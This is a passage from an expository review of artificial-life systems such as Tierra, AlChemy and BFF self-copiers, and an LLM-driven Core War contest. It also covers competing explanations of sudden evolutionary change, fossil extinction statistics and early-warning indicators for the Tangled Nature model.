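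Ray's longest runs come closest to the stop-and-start pattern of Tangled Nature. In these he gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, so that length itself gave no advantage. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Communities of programs 400 to 800 instructions long then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. When Ray favoured long programs instead, the change was usually gradual, with lengths rising until they levelled off in the upper hundreds.

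Two of the communities died out after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. At Tierra's usual error rate, copying the ancestor produces fewer than 0.1 errors on average, while copying a program of 1,000 instructions produces between 0.4 and 1. Ray suggests that the programs had become too long to copy themselves reliably. This is the same limit as the error threshold in Tangled Nature.

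### Coreworld

Steen Rasmussen and colleagues had published a related system, Coreworld, in 1990. Many programs ran at once in a shared memory, and each operation used up some of a local supply of energy. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that Coreworld was often taken over by self-copiers of just two instructions, one that copies and one that starts a new process. When Rasmussen and colleagues put in a larger working self-copier, it failed to spread, and mutations caused by its own copying eventually wiped it out.

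In Tierra, the much longer ancestor fills the memory within about 400,000 instructions. Ray gave each program a protected block because he had noticed that structures in systems like this one destroyed one another on contact. The long succession of hosts and parasites thus depends on this protection, although it doesn't specify any of their relations.

### Functions that make other functions

In the early 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss developed AlChemy, short for algorithmic chemistry. Its agents are mathematical functions written in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take other functions as input and return functions as output. The simplest is the identity function, λx.x, which returns whatever it receives.

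At each step, the computer picks two functions A and B at random, applies A to B and adds the result to the population. A and B both stay in the population, but the computer then removes one function at random to keep the total constant. Suppose that I is the identity function and K is λx.λy.x. Applying K to I gives a new function, F, which ignores its input and always returns I. As long as K is present, I and F therefore help produce each other, and this relation follows entirely from what the functions do.

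*Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry* (Mathis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of organization that Fontana and Buss found. At level 0, functions that copy whatever they act on, usually the identity function, take over. Fontana and Buss then barred collisions that merely copied one of the colliding functions. This gave level 1, a set of functions that produce one another although none copies itself. Level 2 combines two level-1 organizations, joined by extra functions that neither could produce alone.

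Mathis and colleagues reran the original program with small repairs. In one run, they barred copying and began with 1,000 random functions. After about 35,000 collisions, only four functions remained, all of which had appeared within the first few hundred collisions. Of the 16 ways to apply one of these functions to itself or another, 12 produced a member of the set, and the other four would have produced copies, which the rules excluded.

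Mathis and colleagues found that complex organizations were more common than Fontana and Buss had thought. They ran 1,000 simulations with copying allowed. Many ended with only a few types, as expected, but some kept tens or hundreds, and one settled at about 380 despite repeated additions of random functions. Replacing 90% of the population with the identity function destroyed only a minority of the organizations, although the survivors often changed beyond recognition. Most survived partly because the identity function copies whatever it is applied to, so it multiplies other functions as well as itself.

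Level-1 organizations varied widely in stability. Mathis and colleagues tested each organization they selected in two ways, by replacing ten of its functions and, separately, by changing only the random order of the collisions. One organization returned to almost the same set of functions after either change, while another often turned into something entirely different. In a third, a new order of collisions alone always produced a different organization that was itself stable, so knowing every function in that population would not have been enough to predict its future.

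Mathis and colleagues mixed 455 pairs of organizations, and the two coexisted in only 5% of cases. In 27%, one displaced the other, and in 68% the result had little in common with either. The researchers did not look for level-2 organizations that form by themselves, so the result applies only to organizations that evolved separately.

Mathis and colleagues also failed to get complex organizations in AlChemy when they generated the random initial functions by a different method. Those runs collapsed to the identity function even when copying was barred. The team suspects that the results differed because the two methods handle undefined variables differently.

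### Self-copiers from random code

Tierra begins with a working self-copier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked whether a self-copier could arise from random code without selection for it. Their main system, BFF, contains 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or repeat a stretch of code.

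In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs up the programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes and runs it. The code can alter any part of the string, including itself. The computer then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population. No rule scores the programs, and none are added or removed, so a self-copier can spread only by overwriting its partner.

One self-copier that arose this way is a palindrome, so its code reads the same in both directions. It repeats three steps: move the writing pointer left, copy a byte, and move the reading pointer right. This fills the partner with a reversed copy, which works because it is identical to the original.

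Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by measuring how far a compression program could shrink the whole population, beyond what the frequencies of individual bytes would allow. This value is near zero for random bytes and high for many copies of one program. Of 1,000 runs, 40% showed a takeover within 16,000 epochs. A few did so almost immediately, but in one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first self-copier appeared at epoch 2,355.

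Takeovers are sudden in a well-mixed population because a self-copier can roughly double its numbers each epoch. Seventeen doublings turn one program into 131,072, whereas the first self-copier may take thousands of epochs to appear. Takeovers are slower when programs can interact only with near neighbours on a grid, because self-copiers then spread only at the edges of the area they occupy, and the takeover time grows in proportion to the grid's width.

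Some of the initial random strings may already have been self-copiers, or mutation may have produced them. The researchers tested both ideas with further sets of 1,000 runs.

| Conditions | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, mutation, 16,000 epochs | about 40% |
| Random start, no mutation, fixed order of pairings, 16,000 epochs | about 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one handwritten self-copier, 128 epochs | 22% |

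The last two rows suggest that only about 1.4% of the random starts contained a self-copier, since the takeover rate was 0.3% and about one handwritten self-copier in five took over within 128 epochs. That is far too few to explain the 40%. Takeovers were also just as common without mutation, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

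Later work by some of the same researchers at Google weakens that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that detects a self-copier before it has spread. In their version of the system, interacting programs produced the first self-copier after an average of about 5 million programs tested, compared with 29 million for uniformly random generation. But random generation needed fewer programs than interaction when the mix of bytes was well chosen. It took 450,000 when half of the random bytes were instructions, and 94,000 when one useful byte value was added to that half.

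The takeover does need interaction, since a self-copier can't spread if programs never meet. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that assembled code from too many previously copied pieces. Self-copiers still appeared, with only a modest delay under fairly strict limits, but they no longer took over. The 2024 experiments had measured only takeovers, so they could not separate the appearance of self-copiers from their spread.

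Whether self-copiers take over also depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, never had one. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it took 60 bytes, and the shortest in a modified version took 25. The chance that 25 random bytes match a given sequence is about one in 10⁶⁰. Other sequences might also work, but the researchers saw no self-copier arise even after billions of executions. Handwritten ones often took over quickly in both versions, so a language can support self-copiers even if they don't arise in it on their own.

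### After the first takeover

Other self-copiers often follow the first successful one. In the run the researchers traced, the first type could not handle bytes of value zero. Zeros accumulated after it appeared, and then a new family of self-copiers took over.

A longer succession occurred in simulations of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed random 16-byte programs on a grid and let neighbours interact. The first self-copiers used the processor's stack, a temporary store from which values spilled into the neighbouring program. They took over the grid and split into a few coexisting variants. Self-copiers that used a built-in instruction for copying whole blocks of memory usually replaced them later. The researchers say they often saw several such takeovers in a row but don't give a count, so the evidence for what happens after the first takeover is weaker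 than the evidence for the first takeover itself.

### A language model in Core War

Core War, a game from 1984, puts programs called warriors into a shared memory of about 8,000 cells. The aim is to make opposing warriors crash, for example by placing in their path an instruction that stops any process that runs it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. Their method keeps the best warrior of each behavioural kind during the search, so that one early success does not eliminate the others. The winner of each round joins the opponents that the next warrior must face.

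Such a contest could produce cycles like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues counted these cycles among sets of three winners. They found many when each new warrior faced only the latest winner, and 77% fewer when it faced up to ten earlier winners.

The contest also showed signs of converging. The researchers ran it from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written ones. Later winners beat or drew with more of the human-written warriors, and their results became more similar across runs, although their code did not. The convergence was weak, appeared only in averages over many runs, and slowed so much that full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

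Some of this follows from the design. A warrior that can no longer beat an early winner loses points if that winner is still among its opponents, which discourages cycles. Each new opponent also makes less difference as the list grows, so change is bound to slow down. The convergence between separate runs is more surprising. But the old winners never change or disappear, whereas in Tierra an extinct type exerts no pressure on the rest, and a defence against it can decay.

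Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict a warrior's success without running it. They used a text-analysis model to turn its code into a list of numbers, then fitted a simple formula to predict success from those numbers. On warriors not used for the fitting, the formula accounted for 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors each one beat or drew with. The code therefore allows a rough forecast of average performance, even though small changes to it can reverse the result of a battle.

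### Does novelty run out?

Ray wanted Tierra to be capable of open-ended evolution, in which new, unplanned structures and processes keep appearing. Critics often object that such artificial systems produce a burst of novelty and then settle down, or only rearrange what they already have. Ray never saw his communities of programs 400 to 800 instructions long give way to much larger or smaller programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's behaviour "limited but interesting".

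Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021), in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry*, make the related criticism that AlChemy reached each new level only after someone intervened. In the 2024 re-examination, complex organizations also formed without a bar on copying, which partly answers this criticism. But the re-examination doesn't show the system reaching a higher level from there on its own.

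A successful type of program can stop the search for new ones by filling the available space, long before the possible programs run out. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ different strings of 64 bytes, far more than any computer could try. In simulations of another real processor, the Intel 8080, the self-copiers were always two bytes repeated over and over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a more elaborate, looping type replace them, perhaps because the simple ones worked so well.

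One reply is that the runs are too short. In a Tierra run of 526 million instructions, 93 program lengths each reached a population of at least five, and in a run of 2.56 billion instructions, 367 did. The shorter run produced about 18 such lengths per 100 million instructions and the longer one about 14, so by this measure novelty slowed but did not stop.

Others think that the simulated worlds are too small. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million cells. Each agent had a small neural network that turned what it sensed into actions, and its offspring inherited a mutated copy of the network. The agents had no goal or reward, but had to find food and water to survive. They evolved long foraging trips inland and attacks on other agents, and some behaviours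 appeared only in large worlds or were more consistent there. This supports the view that small simulations miss some behaviours, but the results don't show whether new behaviours would keep replacing old ones.

Knierim and colleagues point instead to a missing mechanism, genetic recombination. They believe living things benefit greatly from it, both through sex and through gene transfer between unrelated organisms, and they do not think joining programs in BFF is a good model of either. Finding a form of recombination that works for programs remains an open problem.

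The disagreement is partly about what should count as novelty. In one Tierra run that favoured long programs, programs grew past 23,000 instructions with no sign of a limit, but a longer program does not necessarily do anything new. The first parasite was shorter than its ancestor and had lost the ability to copy itself, yet it introduced a new relation.

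## Competing explanations of sudden change

Long quiet periods and short upheavals occur in Tangled Nature, in Lindgren's repeated games and in Ray's longest runs. In a simulation, a researcher can trace an upheaval to the agent that started it. Fossils show only when things changed and by how much, and different processes can produce the same pattern. The system may have reached a state in which a small disturbance can spread to any size. It may change only when a fluctuation is larger than all earlier ones. The quiet periods may be the time it takes for a rare improvement to be found. The upheavals may also have causes outside the system.

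### Self-organized criticality

If someone drops grains of sand one at a time onto a table, the pile gets steeper until slides carry away as much sand as arrives. After that, another grain may move nothing or set off a slide across the whole pile. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld argued that many slowly driven systems reach such a state without anyone tuning them. They called this self-organized criticality.

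Bak and Kim Sneppen applied the idea to evolution in 1993. Paczuski, Maslov and Bak, in *Avalanche Dynamics in Evolution, Growth, and Depinning Models*, describe the rule. For species in a row, it works as follows:

1. Give each species a random fitness between 0 and 1.
2. Find the species with the lowest fitness. Replace its fitness and that of its two neighbours with new random numbers.
3. Repeat step 2.

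The least fit species mutates or dies out, and this changes the prospects of the species that interact with it. Here is an invented example with five species:

| Step | Fitness of each species |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.69, 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81, 0.35, 0.88, 0.51, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.77, 0.51, 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.93, 0.70, 0.65, 0.82, 0.97 |

Every fitness starts above 0.6. The first replacement produces two values below 0.6, and two more steps remove them. Relative to a threshold of 0.6, this is an avalanche of size 3.

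In a long row, almost all the values eventually lie above a threshold of about 0.667. A rough calculation shows why a threshold exists. Each step replaces the lowest value and its two neighbours with three new values, of which an average of 3f fall below any chosen level f. If the neighbours were always above f, the number of values below f would change by an average of 3f − 1 per step. Avalanches would then die out quickly for f below 1/3 and could go on forever for f above it. In a row, the neighbours are often already low, so replacing them can raise them, which makes the real threshold higher.

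At the threshold, the number of avalanches of size S is proportional to S^(−τ), a power law. For a single row, τ is about 1.07, so avalanches of 1,000 steps are about 12 times rarer than avalanches of 100 steps, and no size is typical. Large and small avalanches start in the same way, so Paczuski and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat mass extinctions as a special kind of event.

### Record dynamics

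Suppose that a system changes only when a random fluctuation exceeds every earlier one. Draw random numbers one after another from the same continuous distribution, and call a number a record if it is larger than all those before it. The largest of the first k numbers is equally likely to be in any of the k positions, so the chance that the kth number is a record is 1/k. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore

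1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

On average, there are 2.9 records in ten draws, 7.5 in a thousand and only 14.4 in a million. The chance of no record between draws 1,000 and 2,000 is exactly one half, the same as between draws 100,000 and 200,000.

Sibani and Dall, in *Log-Poisson statistics and full aging in glassy systems*, use this as an idealized description of glassy materials, which keep rearranging themselves ever more slowly after they form. According to *Extremal noise events, intermittency and Log-Poisson statistics in non-equilibrium aging*, the number of records between time t_w and time t_w + t approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean

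α ln(1 + t/t_w).

The events are a Poisson process in logarithmic time, so they occur at random but at a constant average rate, α, per unit of log time. For a single series of draws, α is 1. It is larger if several parts of the system produce records independently, and smaller if some records have no effect.

Records and rock-paper-scissors dynamics can both produce events whose rate falls as 1/t, so this decline alone does not prove that records are the cause. When losses outweigh wins in rock-paper-scissors, each strategy dominates for longer than the previous one by a roughly constant factor, which makes the rate of takeovers fall as 1/t. These takeovers are evenly spaced in logarithmic time, whereas records are randomly spaced.

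Another competing explanation is a renewal process, in which the wait after each event does not depend on the system's age. If very long waits are common enough, a renewal process also slows down on average. *Aging is a log-Poisson Process, not a Renewal Process* (2018) rejects this explanation for ageing materials, because the counts of events fit a Poisson distribution whose mean grows with the logarithm of time. In a dense suspension of small particles, for example, an event is a particle escaping the cage formed by its neighbours.

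The fit is imperfect even in simulated materials. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* reports more short waits than the theory predicts and attributes the excess to unrelated events in distant parts of the same sample.

### Neutral search

In the late 1990s Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell studied evolving populations in which types do not affect one another's fitness. In their Royal Road problem, each agent is a string of 0s and 1s divided into blocks, and its fitness depends only on how many blocks consist entirely of 1s. Although the fitness function never changes, the average fitness stays level for long periods, which they called epochs, and then jumps.

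Suppose that blocks have ten digits. A block with nine 1s adds no more fitness than a block with none, so unfinished blocks drift at random through 1,023 possible patterns. Ten of these are one digit short of complete. With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.001 per digit, some agent completes a particular block about once every 1,000 generations. If this raises the agent's fitness from 3 to 4, its descendants need only about 32 generations to grow from 1% to 99% of the population.

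Mutation produces change throughout an epoch, but fitness measurements alone don't show it. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* contrasts escape along these neutral paths with escape across a fitness barrier, which is like a ball climbing out of a dip. Neutral search also slows as blocks are completed. The next success takes about 200 generations when five blocks are unfinished and about 1,000 when only one is.

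Indirect invasion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma starts similarly, with AllC drifting through a population of TFT without any advantage. But this drift matters because it changes how well defectors do, whereas an improvement in the Royal Road problem is equally good whoever else is present.

### Outside shocks

Upheavals may also reflect a changing environment, as the physicist Mark Newman argued for fossil extinctions in *Self-Organized Criticality, Evolution and the Fossil Extinction Record* (1996). The sizes of these extinctions are compatible with a power law with an exponent of about 2, which some had taken as a sign of criticality. Newman's model produces a power law more simply, from environmental stresses on species.

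Shocks and interactions can also cause sudden change together. *Environmental Changes, Coextinction, and Patterns in the Fossil Record* (Amaral and Meyer, 1999) models species that form food webs. A species dies out either because the environment changes or because it has lost all its prey. The first extinction has an outside cause, but the structure of the web determines how many others follow.

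A standard Tangled Nature run has no outside shocks, so they cannot cause its transitions. Hall and colleagues also found that the model is not very sensitive to changes in the environment.

### The dispute over Tangled Nature

In *Evolution and non-equilibrium physics. A study of the Tangled Nature Model*, Becker and Sibani (2013) object to self-organized criticality as an explanation because it treats upheavals as fluctuations in a system whose overall statistics stay the same. In the Tangled Nature model, upheavals become rarer over time. Becker and Sibani give the rate of upheavals at generation t as A/t, where A is a constant.

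To estimate A, they took cores from 2,022 runs at ten ages between 1,000 and a million generations. They generated large numbers of mutants for each core and counted those with a reproduction probability above 99.3%, which they treated as enough to destroy the core. From this they calculated how long each core should last, which gave A = 0.26. The growth of the total population gave a separate estimate of 0.28.

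With A = 0.26, a core that exists at generation 1,000 has an even chance of surviving until about generation 14,000, and one that exists at generation 100,000 until about generation 1.4 million. The mean lifetime is infinite, so Becker and Sibani averaged logarithms.

These lifetimes are calculated rather than observed, and the sample changes with age. The researchers had to leave out cores that no mutant could destroy, which left 1,663 runs at young ages but as few as 907 at old ones. The estimate therefore understates how stable old populations are.

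The 1,500 runs by Jones and colleagues are more direct evidence that transitions become rarer over time. They also count against a renewal process, in which each transition resets the clock, because the rate of transitions fell far more steeply than the lengths of the quiet periods would then explain. Jones and colleagues had trouble separating main transitions from the smaller ones that follow closely, so the exact distribution of waits is less certain than the overall decline.

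In this model, a record would be a mutant that gets enough help from the core to overcome the competition term μN. Because N tends to grow, this threshold rises with age, and a mutant that would have destroyed an early core may fail against a later one. In 100 runs that Becker and Sibani followed in fine detail, a mutant usually crossed the threshold just before a transition. But they acknowledge that barriers that grow from one configuration to the next could produce the same timing without any records. Jones and colleagues suggested another cause, weaker fluctuations in the birth rate.

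The slowing does not rule out every form of criticality either. A Bak-Sneppen system takes time to reach its critical state. Until then, its threshold rises only when the lowest fitness exceeds all earlier lowest values, and these rises become rarer as the avalanches between them get longer. A system still approaching criticality therefore also sets records at a falling rate, and this phase lasts longer in larger systems.

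Part of the dispute comes from different versions of the model. Per Arne Rikvold and colleagues have found versions that keep switching between quiet and active periods without any long-term slowing. These versions draw relations from a limited range, such as −1 to 1, whereas Becker and Sibani's distribution has no upper limit. When Becker and Sibani capped the strength of helpful relations, the population stopped growing and fluctuated around a fixed level, which was the same whether they imposed the cap at the start or later. An unlimited supply of stronger relations therefore seems to drive the long slowdown, but switching can continue without that supply.

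### Replacing mutants with migrants

In *Random walk in genome space*, Murase, Shimada and colleagues (2010) used two simplified versions of Tangled Nature to test what sustains the quiet periods. Model A allowed any mixture of help and harm, while Model B allowed only predator-prey relations. In each model, new types arrived either as mutants of the residents or as migrants with entirely random relations.

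With mutants, both models showed the usual quiet periods and upheavals, and the lengths of the quiet periods approximately followed a power law up to ten million generations. With migrants, the set of types changed continually and gradually. The quiet periods were short and hard to identify, and few lasted longer than about 1,000 generations in Model A or 10,000 in Model B.

Murase and colleagues also compared the power spectra of diversity with mutants and with migrants. A power spectrum shows the strength of the slow and fast waves that make up a fluctuating quantity. If successive values are unrelated, all frequencies f are equally strong. In a random walk, strength is proportional to 1/f², so waves ten times slower are a hundred times stronger. In 1/f noise, waves ten times slower are ten times stronger, and the quantity is correlated over very long times. Diversity showed 1/f noise with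 mutants. With migrants, it behaved like a random walk pulled back towards a middle value, and its spectrum followed roughly 1/f² at higher frequencies but levelled off at low ones.

The proposed explanation is that mutants can be only a few mutations away from the residents. In Model A, strings have 25 digits, so a community of ten main types has about 250 neighbours one mutation away, out of 33 million possible types. Once these neighbours have failed to invade, only rarer mutations threaten the community, as in the full model. Migrants can be of any type, so the community has no such protection against them.

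Slower migration stretched the whole process out in proportion but did not restore the pattern, so the difference does not come from how often newcomers arrive. Still, the result may not apply to other models. Newcomers in the Jain-Krishna model also have random links, yet core-shifts there are sudden. That model protects its core by removing only the least populated type, which is usually outside the core.

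The experiment also counts against self-organized criticality. Large rearrangements occurred, but extinction sizes did not follow a power law. In preliminary runs without interactions or differences between types, the stop-and-go pattern disappeared, which shows that mutation and chance deaths alone are not enough to produce it. These runs do not test neutral search, which needs differences in fitness.

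### The dispute over 1/f noise in fossils

Solé, Manrubia and colleagues (1997), in *Self-similarity of extinction statistics in the fossil record*, reported the same kind of spectrum, 1/f noise, in real extinctions. If they were right, extinctions would be correlated over 100 million years or more, and no known process acts over such a long time. One possible explanation was criticality.

The fossil data consist of counts for 77 geological stages over about 544 million years, an average of one count every seven million years. Solé and colleagues drew straight lines between the counts to get a value for every million years. About six in seven values therefore came from the lines rather than from fossils, and neighbouring values on a line are bound to be similar. James Kirchner and Anne Weil objected in 1998 that this interpolation, combined with the method used to calculate the spectrum,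 could produce 1/f noise from data with no correlations. They showed this by simulation, and Solé later confirmed it independently.

Newman and Eble recalculated the spectrum by a more direct method in *Power spectra of extinction in the fossil record*. At high frequencies, its shape depended on how they filled the gaps between data points. It followed 1/f⁴ when they joined the points with straight lines and 1/f² when they spread the extinctions evenly over each stage, as the mathematics of each interpolation predicts. Only the part of the spectrum for times longer than about ten million years contained biological information. A curve with a correlation time of 40 to 45 million years, somewhat less than the 58.5-million-year average life of a family, fitted this part about as well as a power law did. The spectrum therefore no longer supported the claim of 1/f noise, but the data are too sparse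 to rule it out.

### Why a power law is not enough

Even a genuine power law would leave the cause open. Newman and Eble, in *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record*, found that the total number of extinct marine families grows almost exactly as the logarithm of time, if one starts the clock 262 million years before the data begin. The extinction rate at time t on this clock is then

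x = B/t, with B = 3,130 families.

The time the rate spends near a value x is proportional to |dt/dx| = B/x². Low rates therefore last longer than high ones, and the distribution of sizes follows a power law with an exponent of 2, roughly as in the fossil data. The same smooth decline gives a power-law spectrum close to 1/f², so neither pattern requires avalanches.

This explanation cannot account for mass extinctions, because the fitted rate falls only from about 12 families per million years to about 4 over the whole record. Mass extinctions come from the large fluctuations that the smooth curve leaves out.

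Species lifetimes are equally ambiguous, because a model can agree with this fossil statistic without showing a stop-and-go pattern. In all the models that Murase and colleagues tested, lifetimes followed a power law with an exponent of about 2, at least for the short-lived species. Random births and deaths among unsuccessful newcomers are enough to produce this. For longer lifetimes, the curve for Model A with migrants was reasonably close in shape to the curve for fossil families, although this model has no clear quiet periods.

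Several observations do separate the explanations:

| Observation | Criticality | Records | Neutral search | Outside shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of upheavals with age | Constant once the system is critical | Falls as 1/age | Falls as fewer improvements remain | Follows the shocks |
| Sizes of upheavals | Power law | No general prediction | One improvement at a time | Depend on the shocks |
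| Types stop affecting one another | Avalanches stop | No general prediction | Pattern continues | Shocks still kill |
| Two isolated copies of the system | Change at different times | Change at different times | Change at different times | Change together |

For Tangled Nature, these tests are strong evidence against criticality. Record dynamics describes the timing well when relations have no upper limit. The migration test indicates that the waits are long partly because mutation can reach only a small part of the space of types. These two explanations are compatible. The search for a successful mutant resembles the search in the Royal Road problem, except that each new resident changes which mutants can succeed.

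Fossils allow far fewer tests, because nobody can rerun the history of life or switch off its interactions. The closest substitute for isolated copies is to compare groups that interact little, such as families on land and in the sea. If both lose many members at once, an outside shock is the more likely cause. Extinctions at regular intervals would also suggest an outside cause, since avalanches and records have no fixed period. According to *Models of Extinction*, Raup and Sepkoski proposed in 1984 that mass extinctions over the past 250 million years recurred about every 26 million years. That spacing gives only about ten events, too few to establish a regular interval from their dates alone.

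## Warning signs before a transition

Someone watching a single running system cannot compare many runs to find out why configurations end, but they may still be able to tell whether the current one is about to end. They might try to forecast whether a transition is near, when it will come, or what will follow it. A method that works for one of these forecasts may be useless for the others.

### Slower recovery

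Most research on warning signs assumes that a stable state weakens gradually. For a simple case, suppose that a quantity x changes at the rate

dx/dt = r − x²,

where r stands for outside conditions, such as rainfall. As long as r is positive, x settles at √r. After a small push, x returns at a rate of 2√r, so recovery gets slower as r falls towards zero. This is critical slowing down. Once r is below zero, no steady state exists and x collapses. The point at which a stable state disappears or loses its stability is a bifurcation.

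Ecologists can rarely push an ecosystem and time its recovery, but chance disturbances push it constantly. Let y be the distance from the steady state, α the recovery rate and σ the strength of the disturbances. Close to the steady state,

dy = −αy dt + σ dW.

Two measurements taken a time Δ apart then have a correlation of e^(−αΔ), called the lag-1 autocorrelation, and the variance of y is σ²/(2α). When recovery is slow, disturbances pile up before the system can absorb them. The fluctuations get wider, and each measurement looks more like the last. In the example, with measurements one time unit apart:

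| Conditions (r) | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance, compared with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 times |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 5 times |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 10 times |

An observer who knows neither r nor the equation can calculate the recovery rate from the autocorrelation φ, using α = −ln φ/Δ. According to Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, this requires that conditions move slowly and steadily towards a bifurcation, that the system is close enough to it for the standard formulas to apply, that the noise is weak and simple, and that there are enough good data. The last requirement is hard to meet. With 100 measurements and a true autocorrelation of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.04, so the estimated recovery rate could easily be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.15.

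The signs can also appear when no transition is coming. Variance and autocorrelation can both rise because the noise is changing (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*). The signs can also be missing if the observer measures the wrong quantity. A system with many parts has many recovery rates, and only the slowest approaches zero, so a quantity that hardly takes part in the slow recovery will look normal. If one subsystem drives another and the driven one is about to collapse, measurements of the driver contain no warning.

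Detecting a coming transition therefore depends partly on choosing what to measure. MacLaren (2022) studied networks in which some nodes shift earlier than others as the environment changes. A few well-chosen nodes could give as good a warning as the whole network, or a better one. But even within the same network, the best set of nodes depended on the direction of the change.

### When nothing slows down

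Hastings and colleagues list several ways a state can end without a bifurcation. Random noise can push a system out of a stable state, as with the ball in the dip, and so can one large shock. Conditions can change too quickly for the system to keep up, even if it would have survived the same change made slowly. A system can also spend a long time near a state that was never stable and then leave it without any noise or change in conditions. Rock-paper-scissors behaves like this when losses outweigh wins.

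A further difficulty in the Tangled Nature model is that transitions often begin with a new type. Fluctuations in the residents' numbers reflect only the relations among the types already present, so they contain no information about a mutant that doesn't exist yet. The residents could recover from every disturbance as quickly as ever until a successful mutant appears. *Transitions in systems with High-Dimensional Stochastic Complex Dynamics* (Piovani, Grujić and Jensen, 2015) makes the same point about evolving systems in general, noting that bifurcation theory does not cover transitions that start when the system produces new kinds of agent.

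Some configurations weaken measurably, as Jain-Krishna cores do when λ₁ falls, but detecting this requires knowing every link. A warning method for the Tangled Nature model requires similar knowledge.

### An alarm for Tangled Nature

*Forecasting transitions in systems with high dimensional stochastic complex dynamics* (Cairoli, Piovani and Jensen, 2014) describes a four-step method that combines the model's equations with observations of a running simulation.

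1. Average the number of agents of each type over 100 generations. If the equations in step 2 show that this average configuration, n̄, is close to stationary, treat it as the current q-ESS. Otherwise, average over another 100 generations and check again.

2. Write down the average change in the number of agents of each type, ignoring chance. These are the mean-field equations. If p₀ is the probability that a copy is exact, and mⱼᵢ is the probability that a copy of type j turns out to be type i, then

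 dnᵢ/dt = (1/N) {[pᵢ(2p₀ − 1) − d] nᵢ + 2 Σⱼ pⱼ mⱼᵢ nⱼ},

 where the sum runs over all types other than i. The first part covers type i's own births and deaths, and the second covers mutants arriving from other types.

3. Linearize the equations around n̄, which means replacing them with the straight-line approximation that holds for small deviations. This gives a matrix with its own eigenvalues λ. Each eigenvalue belongs to a direction v, a particular combination of increases and decreases in the numbers of the various types. Deviations in that direction grow if the real part of λ is positive and shrink if it is negative.

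4. At each moment, measure how far the actual configuration n(t) has moved in each unstable direction, and multiply by the growth expected over the next unit of time. The indicator Q is the largest result:

 Q(t) = max |e^λ (n(t) − n̄) · v|.

The mutant from the earlier Tangled Nature example, which at first multiplies about elevenfold per generation, shows how Q differs from an ordinary measure of change. In the simplified case where the unstable direction consists of this mutant alone, a single mutant raises Q from 0 to 11. If a resident type has 30 more agents than usual, the configuration is much further from its average, but Q stays at 0 because the surplus will shrink.

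Cairoli and colleagues dated a transition from the moment the configuration was at a distance of more than 150 from its average and stayed there for at least ten generations. Distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in numbers. Smaller deviations were normal within a q-ESS. Across 13,000 transitions, Q was above 10 in a noticeable share of cases from about five generations beforehand, although the overall deviation was usually still in its normal range. The method predicted about 85% to 87% of transitions.

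Most of the missed transitions seem to have come from directions that were only just stable. In about 17% of cases, the system left its configuration along a direction whose eigenvalue was negative but close to zero. In the mean-field equations, a deviation in such a direction shrinks slowly, but a run of chance births and deaths can make it large enough to push the system out of the configuration. Piovani and colleagues confirmed that the number of missed transitions rose with the amount of randomness.

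In more than half of the cases that Piovani and colleagues examined, the alarm came two to five generations before the transition, which is short compared with quiet periods that can last for thousands of generations. An invader needs roughly that long to become common. At elevenfold growth per generation, one mutant has 150 descendants after about two generations. In their example, Q was practically zero until the dangerous mutant arrived, so the alarm detects an invasion early but doesn't predict it.

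Q also doesn't distinguish a harmless invasion from a disastrous one. All three versions of the mutant in the earlier example have the same λ, because λ depends on the help the mutant receives and not on the mutant's effect on the residents.

### What the alarm needs to know

The matrix in step 3 covers every possible type, including those that have never existed. This was feasible because Piovani and colleagues used strings of only 8 digits, which allow 256 types and 65,536 relations, instead of the usual trillion. (Their stated mutation rate, 0.2 per digit, is puzzling. It would make only 17% of copies exact, too few for a type to keep up its numbers by copying alone, so the figure may be a misprint.)

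Exact knowledge of the relations mattered less. Piovani and colleagues added random errors to the relations used for the forecast, while the simulation kept the true ones. With errors of up to about 0.2, on relations that range from −1 to 1, they could still forecast around 70% of transitions, with less than 20% false alarms.

They also tested the method on a replicator equation with 256 strategies and random mutation. The alarm came tens of time steps before a transition, with no false alarms at any threshold they tried. Mutation is the only source of chance in that model, so once a dangerous strategy appears, its growth is almost certain. In Tangled Nature, a promising mutant can still die out by chance. Raising the alarm threshold there led to fewer false alarms but more missed transitions.

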